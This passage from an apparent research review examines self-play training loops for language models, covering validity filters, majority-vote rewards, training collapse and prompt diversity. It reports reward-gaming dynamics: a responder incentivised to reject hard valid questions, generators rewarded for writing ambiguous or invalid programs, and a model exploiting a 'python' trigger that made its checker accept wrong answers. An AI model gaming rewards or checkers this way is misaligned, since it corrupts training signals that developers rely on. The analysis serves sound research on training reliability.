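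GPT-5.6-Sol labelled questions from five rounds of R-Zero's training data. Of the 1,317 that it found invalid, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked information. The responder trains on 1,943 of the labelled questions, both valid and invalid, and learns to answer INVALID when a question is flawed.

- A correct answer to a valid question, or INVALID for an invalid one, earns 1.
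- INVALID for a valid question earns −0.5.
- Any other answer earns 0, and leaving the answer out earns −0.1.

The −0.5 penalty discourages the responder from rejecting everything, but these rewards still encourage it to reject hard questions. If the responder has no chance of solving a question, its reward for answering is 0, so rejecting has a higher expected reward whenever the chance that the question is invalid exceeds one in three. If it would certainly solve the question when valid, that chance must exceed 60% before rejecting is better.

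During self-play, the responder judges each new question nine times. If at least five of the responses are INVALID, the question fails, and the generator's reward is one half minus the share of INVALID responses, or −0.5 if all nine are INVALID. If the question passes both this check and a novelty check, the generator earns an uncertainty reward like R-Zero's. The same checks on validity and agreement decide which questions enter the responder's training set. The original labelled questions make up a tenth of that set, so the responder keeps practising rejection.

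If each response were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine would be right 90% of the time. The real improvement is likely to be smaller because the responses come from the same model and so share many mistakes, as they do in votes on answers.

Li and colleagues tested single responses on 297 held-out questions. By round ten, R-Quest's responder rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions, while R-Zero's rejected at most 26.1% in any round. R-Quest's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and on invalid questions, was 72.9%, so its responder accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones. The rewards give reason to suspect that many of the valid questions it rejected were hard.

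#### Ten rounds of self-play

R-Quest's generator wrote far fewer flawed questions than R-Zero's. The share of R-Quest's questions that were valid was 88.0% in round one and stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four to round ten. R-Zero's share was 49.0% in round ten. GPT-5.6-Sol provided both these figures and the labels used to train the responder, so any kind of flaw it overlooks would be missing from both. The benchmark scores don't have this weakness.

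On the seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Quest scored 51.92 in round ten, its best result, compared with 34.60 for R-Zero. R-Quest's score in every round was higher than R-Zero's best. But the majority answer, used as the label, was correct for only 54.69% of the valid questions in round ten.

Li and colleagues also ran ten rounds with either the validity check or the novelty check removed. The responder's performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but it declined less without the novelty check and stayed above that of the base model. The differences were smaller in the first five rounds, and the table gives the best average score in each subject from those rounds.

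| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| No novelty check | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| No validity check | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| Validity judge frozen after its initial training | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |

The version with a frozen judge scored slightly lower in mathematics than the one with no validity check, but higher in the other two subjects. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to keep learning. The differences are small enough that the order could be due to chance, so the late collapse is better evidence for the validity check than any score in the table.

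The labelled questions may also have helped because the valid ones come with verified answers. A small part of the responder's training therefore always used correct labels, which could have kept its mathematical performance stable whether or not the filter worked.

### Validity without a single right answer

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6-Sol to count a question as invalid if it is "meaningful but open-ended". This rule makes sense for a loop that compares final answers, but in ordinary assistant training it would exclude requests for advice, stories and most explanations.

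Requiring a prompt to contain all the relevant information would also exclude too many good prompts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares good prompts to useful maps, which leave things out. A person who asks for a birthday speech rarely lists everything it should mention.

A better test for an open-ended prompt is whether some responses to it are clearly better than others. "Help me plan dinner for six people" passes, since a good response could suggest a menu that suits most guests and ask about allergies. Even the question about an unknown number of blue marbles can pass if the judge gives full marks for pointing out that the total is missing. So a prompt's validity depends on both its wording and how the loop scores the answers.

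Developers could try to automate this test by showing several judges the same two answers and checking whether they prefer the same one. But judges might agree because they all prefer longer answers, or disagree about a good request for a poem because their tastes differ.

### Keeping some unanswerable prompts on purpose

People often ask assistants questions that rest on a false premise or leave out something important. The right response may be to correct the premise, ask for the missing detail or decline to answer. If the loop filtered out every such prompt, the responder would get no practice at these responses.

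Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of training models only on answerable problems. They used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then gave them unanswerable questions. Training could cut the rate at which a model said "I don't know" by more than 80%.

In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that detail, it could also be 37, erased from the numbers 27 to 44. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

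Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. A model trained on this mixture identified the blackboard problem as having no unique answer. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable math questions and its accuracy on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

| Model | Declined, answerable training only | Declined, 10% unanswerable | AMC accuracy, answerable training only | AMC accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
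|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |

The mixture worked for three of the four models, and these also became much more likely to decline unanswerable factual questions. All four models lost between 3 and 10 points of accuracy on the AMC problems, and at most 5 points on the other four mathematics benchmarks. Shi and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. The size of the AMC loss is uncertain because there are only 40 problems. Some of it may come from flawed training data, since about 13% of the altered questions failed a manual check.

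Other models show a similar weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included false premises and missing details, and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. The models may detect the problem without mentioning it, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to decline.

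Training can make a model better at declining unanswerable questions without ruining its other abilities. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining such questions and correctly identifying what was missing, and it still performed well on answerable ones. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

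Asking for clarification is a harder skill, because the model has to judge both when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone didn't work, as models either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They instead rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability a frozen model gave to the correct answer. A separate reward depended on whether the request was ambiguous.

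Removing details from complete requests can produce training data for this skill. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* does this with open-ended requests, and the training improved results for both real and simulated users. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does the same for software, using real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub.

In these last two projects, the developers removed the missing information themselves, so they can reward the responder for asking about it. A flawed prompt that gets into a majority-vote loop by accident has no label identifying what is missing. The responder earns its reward by matching the most common guess, which trains it to guess. Developers can therefore filter out accidentally flawed prompts and still add a separate set of unanswerable prompts with suitable rewards.

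R-Quest already does something like this. If the labelled questions it reuses are a representative sample, about 6% of its training set consists of invalid questions whose correct answer is INVALID. A real user would need more help than that one word, so an open-ended version would have to reward the responder for explaining the problem or asking a useful question. It would also be safer not to reward the generator for writing these prompts, since that would create an incentive to produce impossible ones again.

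## What happens when invalid prompts enter the training set?

Validity checks take computing time and reject some good prompts, so developers may be tempted to loosen them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the same self-play loop with and without a validity filter under several rewards. On Python programs, every version without the filter collapsed, even when the responder's reward depended on the true answer.

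### Seven versions of one loop

The generator writes a short Python function and an input, and the responder predicts the output. One 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles for up to 700 training steps. The filter resembles the one in Absolute Zero. It admits a program to the training pool only if the program runs without an error and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any program in a readable format enters the pool.

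The responder is trained with one of two rewards. Under true checking, an answer receives 1 if it matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. Under the agreement reward, the responder writes 16 answers, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it. An answer that appears ten times receives 10/16, even if it is wrong.

The generator's reward is 1 − p, where p is the responder's success rate, so it is higher for programs that the responder gets wrong more often. The algorithm estimates p by comparing eight new answers from the responder with either the program's true output or the output the generator gave for it.

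The model's pre-training data included a lot of Python, and some Python programs don't have a single definite output, so Pu and colleagues built a small artificial language as a control. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every accepted expression has exactly one whole-number value. With x = 3 and y = 4, for example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) is 12.

The table gives accuracy at predicting outputs after training. Before training, it was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the small language.

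| Filter | Generator's p based on | Responder's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True checking | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True checking | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True checking | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
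| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The Python results are strong evidence that the filter helps. The filtered runs also improved on two related tests, predicting inputs and writing code, while the unfiltered runs collapsed on both.

The agreement reward contains no information about which answer is right, so much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.67 under it probably came from abilities the model already had, such as stating an answer in a form the checker accepts. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter coding model in *CompassPlay* scored 51% on a closely related benchmark before any self-play.

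Results for the small language are harder to interpret. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The two unfiltered runs with true checking can't be distinguished from the starting model, and the one that scored 0.58 can't be distinguished from the filtered runs either. The experiment covers one 4B model and two versions of the same kind of task, and the table doesn't show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

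### Two routes to collapse

The agreement reward alone can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose ten of the responder's 16 answers are the same wrong answer and the other six are right. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.63 and each right one gets 0.38. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 answers agree, every advantage is zero and nothing moves the responder back toward the right answer.

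Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the responder's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In both unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the answers nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Bad prompts earned more reward than good ones in this setup, because the responder could agree most easily on prompts with ambiguous outputs.

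*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) suggests how agreement on some prompts could ruin the answers to others. Some of what a model learns is specific to one problem and gets a training signal only when that problem comes up. A general habit, such as a preference for answering 0, gets a signal from every problem. In Ding's theory, learning about each problem slows down as the number of problems grows, but the growth of the shared habit does not. With enough problems, the habit dominates and the model gives one answer to everything. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small Transformer, the collapse disappeared, and restoring the direction brought it back.

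The habit grows only while the responder is undecided, which, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, means it gives each answer a probability between 21% and 79%. Ding studied fixed problems without a generator, but unanswerable prompts could plausibly strengthen the habit by giving the responder more questions on which it is undecided.

The second route also undermines true checking. Without the filter, the generator wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. For example, a program that puts three words into a Python set and then lists them can list them in a different order from run to run. If all six orders are equally likely, even a perfect responder will match the recorded output only one time in six, so the generator will keep receiving a reward of about 0.83. As such programs fill the pool, the reward becomes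 a worse measure of whether the responder understood the code.

The results on the small language support this explanation, since it has no ambiguous programs and the runs with true checking did not collapse there. But an uninformative reward should leave the responder roughly where it started, whereas accuracy on Python fell from 0.14 to almost zero. Something else must have contributed, possibly the weights that the two roles share.

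#### Why access to the truth made things worse

Two of the unfiltered Python runs used the agreement reward and differed only in how the generator measured difficulty. The run that used true outputs collapsed faster, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute this to a generator with access to the truth writing cleaner programs, which make the responder's answers converge sooner, while messy programs scatter the answers and delay consensus.

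The other generator also has an incentive to write messy programs. If its stated output is wrong, a responder that answers correctly never matches it, so p is 0 and the generator gets the full reward of 1.

Clean programs can't be the whole explanation. The filtered run with the same two rewards trained only on valid programs and reached 0.67. Perhaps the invalid prompts supply a wrong consensus and the clean ones help it spread, but the experiment doesn't test this. In the small language, the run with access to the truth ended at 0.38 and the run without it ended at 0.18, so the paradox is more about the speed of one collapse than the final result.

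### How much leakage is too much?

Pu and colleagues also tried filters that let some invalid programs through. At a leak rate of 5%, each program that fails the check has a 5% chance of entering the pool. The share of admitted programs that are invalid also depends on how often the generator's programs fail. If half of them fail, about 5% of the admitted programs are invalid, but if nine in ten fail, 31% are invalid.

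The experiment covered seven leak rates from 0 to 100% on Python, using the agreement reward and the generator without access to the truth. The training signals went wrong before accuracy on held-out programs collapsed. At a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training prompts rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

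A second measure, which averaged output prediction with easier and less closely related tasks, lost almost all of its gain from training at a 40% leak. It rose from 0.313 to 0.619 with no leak, but only to 0.329 with a 40% leak. Compared only with the starting model, this average seemed to hold up for longer, because it fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

#### A theory of noisy checkers

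Pu and colleagues compare these results with a theory from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. It concerns a checker that makes mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, and its central quantity is

J = (share of right answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows the process. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability q of a wrong answer changes at the rate −η(J/σ)q²(1 − q)², where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of this rate depends only on J. Rad and colleagues found the predicted turning point at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise.

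A leaky filter admits all valid programs and a fraction of the invalid ones, so Pu and colleagues calculate its J as 1 minus the leak rate. At a 40% leak rate, J is 0.6, yet training collapsed. They conclude that self-play amplifies noise, because invalid prompts in the pool shift the generator towards writing more invalid prompts.

That may well happen, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Rad and colleagues' J describes how a checker scores answers, while the J in the leak experiment describes which prompts a filter admits. The leak experiment also used the agreement reward, which favors a wrong answer whenever most of the responder's answers agree on it, however good the filter is. A fairer test would vary the leak rate under true checking.

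The leak rates give a rough sense of scale for other filters, though the tasks differ too much for the thresholds to carry over exactly. R-Zero's agreement filter accepted invalid questions at a higher rate than valid ones, giving it a J of about −0.31. R-Quest's trained responder accepted 13.6% of invalid questions in single responses, which would fall in the range where Pu and colleagues saw distorted training signals but good accuracy.

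#### Loosening the filter later

Pu and colleagues tested whether a leak does less harm once the responder has learned the basics. They trained with a strict filter for 150 steps, then allowed a 5% leak. The run performed about as well as the strict one until step 400. By step 450 its accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict filter, and at step 500 it was 0.481 compared with 0.686.

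The long delay would make sense if invalid programs built up in the pool, which holds up to 16,384 tasks and keeps reusing old ones. Early training wouldn't protect the responder, because the agreement reward has the same flaw at step 400 as at step 1. But a 5% leak from the start ended with an accuracy of 0.668, about 20 points higher than the delayed leak, and there is no obvious reason why a later leak should do more damage. Runs may differ a lot by chance, so this result is weak evidence about when a filter can safely be loosened.

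#### Running out of usable prompts

The strict filter also had a drawback, because only about 0.7% of the generator's output was eligible for the pool late in training. In the run with true checking for both roles, the responder learned quickly for 160 steps while new programs arrived, improved slowly until step 440 by practicing on old ones, and then stopped improving.

Admitting invalid programs didn't help. The eligible share stayed flat for leak rates up to 20% and rose only where training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues infer that difficulty was the bottleneck, since few of the generator's programs suited the responder's level. They recommend keeping the filter strict and occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

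### Why noise does less harm on fixed tasks

In studies with fixed tasks, training often tolerates a fair number of mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 simple programming problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. When they reversed all the results for a problem at once, a noise rate of up to 15% lowered peak accuracy by at most 2 points. At 10%, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.886 instead of 0.901. The damage became severe only at 40%.

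These errors were unusually harmless because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones on each pass through the data, so a problem with reversed results on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes on the same tasks. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that judged whether code would pass, accuracy reached only 0.704. A 30-billion-parameter judge brought it back to 0.871.

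Permanent label errors harm some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of mistake that majority voting makes. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%.

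Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are less optimistic. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong labels from an earlier study and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed those, performance fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8% when every label was wrong. They also checked 600 real examples of turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Models trained on the uncorrected examples did 5 to 12% worse than models trained on the corrected ones.

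Even these losses are small compared with a fall from 0.67 to nearly zero. The kind of error probably explains more of the difference than the number of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a case where the trigger "python" made the checker accept wrong answers. Training collapsed when the trigger always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it.

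A generator can produce more of the tasks that have faulty labels, so the loop can repeatedly trigger a flaw that would be only occasional in a fixed task set. A tolerance of 15% on fixed tasks therefore doesn't show how many invalid prompts a co-evolving loop can absorb.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues argue that self-play research has focused too much on rewards. They claim that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable, and that no reward is enough without one. Both claims need qualifying, but other evidence supports the importance of the prompts themselves. For example, Li and colleagues found that repairing invalid questions improved the responder.

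The small language is an exception to the second half of the claim, since true checking prevented collapse there without an explicit filter. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a filter by ruling out ambiguous outputs. That is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from having a filter to having prompts with definite answers. A filter is one way to meet that requirement, and a reward might be another. These experiments don't show whether penalizing the generator for invalid programs could have kept them rare, because its reward included no such penalty.

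The first half may hold only for a limited time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority voting on an existing set of mathematics problems, so no generator could corrupt them. Accuracy rose and then fell. They tuned four settings across five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement, and nearly all combinations eventually declined. Even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps, longer than any of Pu and colleagues' runs. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse after 500 steps when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions with majority voting.

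He et al. also found that training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while 512 or more led to collapse. Few new programs entered Pu et al.'s pool late in training, so its limited variety may have helped keep the filtered runs stable.

Changing the reward can prevent this kind of collapse when the set of problems doesn't change. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) gave a bonus for rare answers during majority-vote training on MATH-500. In their theory, the bonus works if its weight exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of answers per problem, or about 0.37 for 16 answers. If the algorithm adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the weight must be two to three times larger. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of single answers. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats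 all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one.

Researchers who report gains from a better generator reward usually already have an exact checker. *CompassPlay* is a clear example because it changes only the generator's reward in a loop that runs every program. Average coding accuracy was 46.6% before training and 55.0% after training only the responder. A difficulty reward for the generator raised it to 56.9%, and *CompassPlay*'s reward raised it to 58.4%. Training only the responder therefore produced about 70% of the total gain. On mathematics, the difficulty reward added nothing over training only the responder, and *CompassPlay*'s reward beat it by 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs.

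Bailey and colleagues credit their quality reward with preventing drift, but Lean also checks every proof that the responder trains on. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), optimization software verifies each generated problem before it enters the pool. These studies show that rewards can improve a loop that already excludes unanswerable prompts, but they provide little evidence on whether a reward could replace the check.

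An exact check also cannot replace a good reward. In one version of *CompassPlay* for theorem proving, the generator could see its reference theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of that reference. The responder had proved all of them, so a validity filter would not have rejected any.

The dispute also depends on having a program that can determine whether a prompt is valid, and no such program exists for open-ended requests. Language Self-Play adds a reward for quality for these requests, but both that reward and any filter would have to rely on a judge that can make mistakes.

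## Why do generators repeat themselves, and what keeps prompts varied?

A valid prompt that is well matched to the responder can still be worthless if the responder has already practised the same exercise many times. No check on a single prompt can detect this. Generators drift towards repetition because reinforcement learning makes them more likely to produce the kinds of prompts that have already earned reward, and loops like R-Zero have little to counteract this. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

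Suppose a generator writes divisibility puzzles 10% of the time, and they earn 0.1 more reward than its other questions. Each update makes them more common. The KL penalty is meant to limit this, but reruns of R-Zero set its strength β to only 0.01. At that strength, the best generator under the penalty would increase the ratio of puzzles to other questions by a factor of e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. Training stops long before that point, but the penalty is too weak to preserve variety. The reward also doesn't bring back a kind of question that the generator has stopped writing, because questions earn reward only when they are written.

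Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, measured the same concentration in a simpler setting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems with correct answers. Its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 over the first 100 steps. If a model narrows this quickly on varied human problems, a generator that receives the same instruction every time will probably narrow too. (Some loops vary the instruction by adding a document or an example.)

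R-Zero's generator also has no record of its earlier questions, and the repetition penalty compares only questions in the same batch. Once the responder masters one kind of question, the generator can switch to another, then return to the first a round or two later without a penalty.

Generators may be even more prone to repetition when they write open-ended prompts. In their survey, Yu and colleagues expect generators in open-ended domains to favor clean, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. Without an exact checker, it is also harder to tell whether a familiar task is still useful.

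### Measuring repetition

Researchers use four main measures, and they can disagree about the same set of prompts.

- BLEU is the wording score behind R-Zero's repetition penalty. Take "What is the sum of the first 40 odd numbers?" and change 40 to 50. The two versions share 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word runs, 5 of 8 three-word runs and 4 of 7 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.71. A puzzle about rows of theatre seats can ask for the same sum without sharing any run of three words, and then it scores 0.
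- Self-BLEU applies this to a whole set by scoring each text against all the others and averaging. For the two odd-number questions it is 0.71. Adding the theatre puzzle brings it down to a little under 0.5, although the set contains no new exercise.
- Embedding distance uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. For the tiny lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the distance 0.04. Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers.
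- The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Four identical questions score 1, four completely unrelated ones score 4, and two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 2. Partial similarity gives values in between, so two questions with a cosine of 0.5 count as about 1.75 questions.

To compute a Vendi score, a program builds a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of items, finds its eigenvalues and divides each by their total. If λ stands for the resulting shares, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score is only as reliable as those similarities. If the embedding model places the theatre puzzle far from the odd-number questions, the puzzle will also count as new in the Vendi score.

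Even if prompts are grouped perfectly by type, different measures of variety can give opposite results. Suppose a set of 100 prompts has 60 of one type and 40 others that are each unique, and a later set has 10 types with 10 prompts each. The number of types has fallen from 41 to 10, but the prompts are more evenly spread, so the chance that two drawn at random with replacement are the same type has also fallen, from 36% to 10%.

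Two measures of diversity can move in opposite directions in practice. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on its own text. After nine generations, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words than at the start, yet the chance of drawing the same word twice had almost halved. The experiment was on words, not prompts, but a single diversity score could be misleading about task types in the same way.

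Studies of answers also show that wording can stay varied while content becomes more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the meanings of models' answers converged while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for varied solutions to mathematics problems did not preserve the variety of its solution methods.

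### How repetition gets past R-Zero's penalty

R-Zero lowers each question's reward by the share of the batch that belongs to the same wording cluster. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues tested how well those clusters match the questions' mathematical tasks. They had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 questions from the fifth round by task, ignoring changes of wording, notation and numbers. Three task types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters.

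Splitting a question type into 22 clusters almost removes the penalty. If the type makes up 30% of the batch and forms one cluster, the penalty for each of its questions is 0.30. If it forms 22 equal clusters, the penalty is 0.014. Even if those 22 clusters filled the entire batch, the penalty would be less than 0.05.

Even when the clustering works, the penalty is mild. Suppose a familiar type of question splits the responder's answers evenly and gets the full reward of 1 before the penalty, while new questions average 0.6 because the generator can't yet judge their difficulty. The familiar type gets a higher reward after the penalty until it fills 40% of the batch. The loop could therefore become quite repetitive even if it detected repetition perfectly.

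In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues give examples of questions they expect a BLEU filter to miss. Three of them ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS so that no two vowels are adjacent. One begins "How many ways can you arrange" and another "How many ways are there to arrange". By the standard formula, however, the BLEU score between these two is about 0.57, and R-Zero's clustering uses a threshold of 0.5. The penalty would probably have caught them if they had been in the same batch, but it missed them because the generator wrote them in different rounds.

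Another pair does show the weakness of comparing wording. In one question, a town paints 10 houses in a row red, blue or green, with no two neighbors the same. In the other, a mayor assigns colors from a palette of 10 to 20 numbered houses. Both ask for the number of ways to color a line, but they have few phrases in common. (The second also says that each house gets a "unique" color, which is impossible with 20 houses and 10 colors, so it is arguably invalid as well as repetitive.)

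A better penalty therefore needs a memory of past questions and a way to compare what they ask. R-Diverse adds both.

### R-Diverse: remembering earlier questions

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became more alike during training, both within each round and compared with earlier rounds. The wording penalty fell over the same period, which would normally indicate growing variety. GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors and labeled 71% of them duplicates at first, rising to 84%.

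These percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o had instructions to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of old questions also grows each round, which makes a match easier to find. The comparison with R-Diverse is more informative, because R-Diverse's duplicate share fell from 59% to 53% under the same conditions.

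#### Comparing solution programs

R-Diverse compares the methods that questions require instead of their wording.

1. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it. The program contains no comments or story words, only abstract names such as x and y, and the numbers from the question go into a separate list of inputs.
2. A second model turns the program into an embedding.
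3. The cosine between two embeddings measures how similar the questions are.

A question about the 35 heads and 94 legs on a farm and one about the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park both reduce to a pair of linear equations, so the programs that solve them are nearly the same. R-Diverse groups the questions in a batch by how similar their programs are and penalizes large groups, as R-Zero does with similar wording.

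It also stores the embeddings of questions from earlier rounds that passed the difficulty filter. Each new question gets a second penalty based on this memory:

½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term discourages near-copies of a single old question. The second discourages questions from areas the generator has already covered heavily, even if they don't closely resemble any one earlier question. If a question's highest similarity is 0.9 and its average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. In R-Diverse, a question that splits the responder's answers evenly earns 0.5 before penalties, so this one would earn at most 0.2 after them.

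Finally, old questions make up 30% of the responder's training set, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills while the new questions keep changing.

#### Five rounds without a decline

The table gives average scores on the same seven mathematics benchmarks used for R-Zero.

| Round | R-Diverse, 4B model | R-Diverse, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| 1 | 48.98 | 54.18 |
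| 2 | 50.07 | 54.70 |
| 3 | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| 4 | 51.63 | 55.95 |
| 5 | 52.59 | 56.46 |

Both models improved in every round, whereas the 4B model trained with R-Zero had fallen to 42.9 by round five. The steady rise is somewhat uncertain, because between rounds three and four the 4B model's score on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, jumped from 6.25 to 16.04 while its average on the other six benchmarks fell by half a point. By round five, though, that average was 1.4 points above its round-three level.

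The extra penalties did not disrupt the difficulty target. In each round, the responder correctly answered 47% to 51% of a sample of the questions the generator wrote for it.

Removing parts of the system from the 4B run lowered the final average.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.18 |
| No program step (embed the question text) | 50.79 |
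| No program comparison at all | 50.50 |
| No memory penalty, but with replay | 49.88 |
| No memory penalty or replay | 49.62 |

Memory seems to matter somewhat more than the program comparison, but gaps of a point or so may be due to chance. Replay could also help for a reason unrelated to variety. R-Zero's pseudo-labels were more accurate in early rounds than in later ones, so mixing in old questions may reduce the share of wrong labels.

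*Questioning the Questions* reports a much smaller advantage for R-Diverse over R-Zero. Li and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description and compared each method's best score over five rounds. R-Diverse reached 49.82 and R-Zero 49.10, a difference of 0.72 points, compared with 3.52 in the R-Diverse paper. On a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, the difference was 0.36. They were comparing R-Diverse with their own method and may not have matched every detail. Best scores also can't show whether R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's later decline, the main advantage claimed for it.

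### Vocabulary dropout: blocking words at random

Dineen and colleagues keep a generator's output varied by blocking part of its vocabulary. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each batch, their algorithm picks a new random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary and gives those tokens zero probability. It never blocks the few tokens needed to format a question and answer.

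Suppose a question template the generator often uses needs ten particular tokens. With 25% of tokens blocked, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches (0.75¹⁰). In the rest, the generator has to find another phrasing or question. It can't learn a single substitute, because that may be blocked next time.

The blocking applies both while the generator trains and while it writes the responder's training questions. It needs no extra model or computation. The rest of the loop follows R-Zero, except that the responder is rewarded for matching the generator's stated answer instead of a majority vote. Dineen and colleagues ran five rounds on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with three runs per setting.

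#### The collapse comes early

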